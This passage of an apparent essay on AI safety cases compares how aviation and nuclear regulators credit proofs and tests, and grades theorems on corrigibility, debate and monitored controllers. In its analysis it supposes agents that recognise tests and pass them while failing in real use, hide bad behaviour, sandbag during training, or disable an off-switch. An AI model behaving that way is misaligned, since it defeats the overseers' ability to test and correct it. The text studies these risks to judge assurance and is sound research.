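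The tests must also resemble real use. Salako and Zhao (2022) assessed a nuclear protection system in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* and found that treating test results as independent can make the conclusions extremely optimistic. Software with an unacceptable failure rate may still be very likely to pass a long series of tests. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) gives two possible reasons. The test inputs may all be easy, or the procedure that generates them may never reach the inputs on which the software fails. A few failures can make a test series more convincing, presumably because they show that the tests can find faults, but a single dangerous failure rules out any claim that the system is perfect.

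Clean runs of an earlier version count for a retrained model only if someone can show that the relevant behaviour stayed the same.

Clean runs also can't rule out an agent that recognizes tests. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an agent recognizes tests, passes them and would fail in real use. Even a million clean runs would not reduce that chance, so the developer can't claim a failure probability below about 1%, which is 250 times the figure calculated above. Dalrymple and colleagues argue for proofs partly because testing can't easily rule out such deception. Their argument works for a proof about a gate that every action must pass through, but a proof about an idealized agent doesn't help, because the doubt is whether the deployed model is that agent.

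### How regulators give credit

Aviation has detailed rules for when a proof may replace a test. The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, and its supplement DO-333 covers formal methods. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency recognizes both documents in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), but tells applicants not to use a supplement on its own. A proof can therefore earn credit for particular objectives within a larger process, but a proof alone can't get the software approved.

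Brown, Delseny and colleagues described the supplement in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context* while their group was drafting it. Developers may use formal analysis to show that detailed requirements comply with broader ones, that requirements don't conflict, and that the source code meets them. Formal analysis may also replace tests of some properties of the compiled program, such as its longest running time or memory use, but testing remains mandatory and is still the main way to verify that program. To get credit in the compiled program for a property proved of the source code, a developer must also show that compilation preserved it. The method must never report a property as true when it may be false, and developers should verify every assumption the analysis makes. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1037 Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object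 Code* (2020) adds that using formal methods doesn't change the objectives the compiled program must meet.

Joyce (2011), another member of the drafting group, explains in *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* that the supplement requires a formal model to be a *conservative representation*, meaning that whatever is true of the model is also true of the thing it describes. In his example, a simplified model of a power controller leaves out one of the controller's three inputs. The model implies that the power stays off until a certain signal arrives, which is false for the real controller. Most theorems about idealized agents would fail this condition, because a trained network can do things that a perfect optimizer never would. A theorem with error terms comes closer to meeting it, since it covers every system within a stated distance of the ideal one.

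Airbus has used proofs in place of some tests for years. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) reports that its engineers prove that individual functions meet their detailed requirements in parts of the critical software on the A400M, A380 and A350. This takes less effort overall than testing each function, largely because it makes maintenance easier. The engineers still test how the functions work together, including their timing and interaction with the hardware.

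Testers usually measure how much of the code their tests exercise, because unexercised code may serve no purpose or point to a missing requirement. A proof provides no such measurement, so DO-333 replaces it with four checks. Developers must show that they have verified each requirement and justified their assumptions, that the requirements cover all inputs and outputs, that no data flows where it shouldn't, and that no code lacks a requirement. Moy and Ledinot acknowledge that formal methods can't find every missing requirement. Cofer and Miller's *DO-333 Case Studies* uses a flight guidance system to show what kind of evidence proofs can supply.

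The rules for neural networks are less settled. *IPC Project ForMuLA* reports a joint study by EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace on formal methods for machine learning. In a talk on the study, Cofer (2023) described formal methods as an "anticipated" means of meeting some certification objectives. The study's example was a system that estimates remaining useful life, a much narrower task than choosing actions. EASA has since completed a research project that included guarantees about how well models generalize and how robust they are, and it plans to use the project in writing rules. In 2026, Kirov's *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation* described a dedicated standard, ED-324/ARP6983, as still in development.

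British nuclear regulators rely more on independent checks and on limits to how much anyone may claim. Bishop and colleagues quote the 2006 edition of the regulator's safety principles, which requires a team independent of the supplier to check the finished software and how it was produced. Someone independent must also assess the test programme. The developer must compensate for any weakness in the production process with measures that address that particular weakness.

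Littlewood and Rushby report that British assessors commonly reject any claim that a system's failure probability is below about one in 10,000 or one in 100,000. This *claim limit* allows for mistakes that nobody has thought of. Under the stricter limit, a theorem that bounds the failure probability at one in a million would support a claim of one in 10,000 at best, even if all its assumptions had passed every test.

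### Keeping a record of particular doubts

Developers can't tell from a single number for $x$ which assumption to work on. In 2020, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed *Assurance 2.0*, a method that includes each doubt in the safety case as a *defeater*, a specific reason why a claim or argument might be wrong. For the off-switch theorem, one defeater is that the robot could disable its switch and then look under the wrapping itself.

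Developers investigate each defeater. They may find evidence that it is unfounded, or they may have to change the argument or the system. If they can do neither, they keep the defeater in the case as a residual doubt and must explain why its consequences are acceptable. They aim for an *indefeasible* case, one that no realistic new information would overturn.

Under Assurance 2.0, assessors also consider how well a piece of evidence distinguishes a true claim from a false one. Suppose a well-behaved agent passes a test 99% of the time, and an agent that hides bad behaviour passes it 95% of the time. A pass multiplies the odds that the agent is well behaved by only 99/95, or about 1.04. If an assessor was 90% confident before the test, a pass raises that to about 90.4%. The same pass would be strong evidence if an agent that hides bad behaviour passed only 5% of the time.

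Developers can't record a doubt that nobody has imagined, so a claim limit is still useful. A long list of resolved defeaters could also seem complete when it isn't. But for a theorem about an agent, this method has a clear advantage over guessing a single $x$, because most of the defeaters come directly from the theorem's assumptions.

### Credit for a theorem nobody has tested

People disagree about how much a theorem should count before anyone has tested its assumptions on the system, and the strictest view is that it should not count at all. Without evidence about $x$, any value is a guess, and the conservative rule gives no useful limit if $x$ might be close to 1. Proponents can also cite the aviation rule that developers should verify every assumption. But testing relies on untested assumptions too, such as that future users will behave like the testers. Regulators also don't always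 wait for direct tests. At Sizewell B, they accepted the one-in-1,000 claim because of the production process and an extensive analysis of the software, and the tests that supported it came after licensing.

A more permissive view gives a theorem conditional credit, so a safety case may state the theorem's conclusion if it also states everything the conclusion depends on. Critics can then see what to challenge. Dalrymple and colleagues define their guarantees this way, relative to a model of the world. They compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later helped reduce the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. The comparison is somewhat generous to theorems about ideal agents, because engineers can measure the strength of steel and the load on a bridge. Conditional credit is also risky because a busy decision-maker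 may remember the conclusion without its conditions.

A third option is to use the theorem only to decide what to build and where to test, and to base the claimed failure probability on the test results. Joyce notes that people often use models that are not conservative representations, because these models reveal real problems. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* cites a related view from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead of writing safety cases. But a theorem can also mislead designers, as when the warehouse robot did worse after an engineer corrected only one of its two errors. This approach also gives up the main attraction of a proof, its coverage of situations nobody can test.

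The strict view seems right about the failure probability that a developer may claim from a theorem about idealized agents. The theorem is still useful, though, because its assumptions give the developer a list of things to measure.

### Grades of credit

The scale below follows the aviation practice of giving credit for one claim at a time, so the same theorem can earn different grades for different claims or systems. No regulator uses this exact scale.

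| Grade | What the proof may do | Evidence it requires |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing in the safety case | None; this grade applies if an assumption clearly fails and nobody can bound the effect |
| Guide | Help designers decide what to build and testers decide what to measure | A checked proof and, for each assumption, an observation that would count against it |
| Conditional | Support a claim that begins with "if" | Tests of the main assumptions on the trained system, a bound that is not vacuous at the measured errors, and a recorded defeater for every remaining doubt |
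| Quantified | Lower the failure probability that the developer claims | All of the above, a documented basis for $x$, clean tests of the same version in realistic conditions, and an independent review |
| Replacement | Take the place of specified tests | A proof about the running code or a conservative representation of it, a sound tool, verified assumptions, and tests of how the parts work together |

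Nayebi's corrigibility theorem earns the grade of guide for a current language-model agent. Its error terms specify what to measure, but nobody has identified five separate utilities in such an agent or measured their accuracy. The single-round version could earn conditional credit for a system designed around those utilities, if testers found that the errors were small enough for the bound to be useful in the situations the agent itself creates. The many-round version earns no credit for an agent with a discount factor of 0.9, because the required condition on the safety margins can't hold.

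The debate theorem is also a guide for now. Researchers can use it to design training and decide what to test, starting with its stability assumption. Conditional credit would require evidence that this assumption holds for real research questions and that the models are not holding back during training. For quantified credit, developers would also have to show that human judgments in the debates lead to true answers.

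A monitored controller can earn much more credit, but for narrower claims. A proof about the refund gate's running code could replace tests of the arithmetic that enforces the £500 limit, but developers would still have to test the network, the disk and the connection to the bank. The proof for a car with a ModelPlex monitor could earn quantified credit on roads where the car's motion nearly always passes the check on the physics, but at most conditional credit on a track like the one where that check failed two-thirds of the time. The proof about the gate earns no credit for the claim that the refund agent pays the right customers, because the gate only adds up the amounts.
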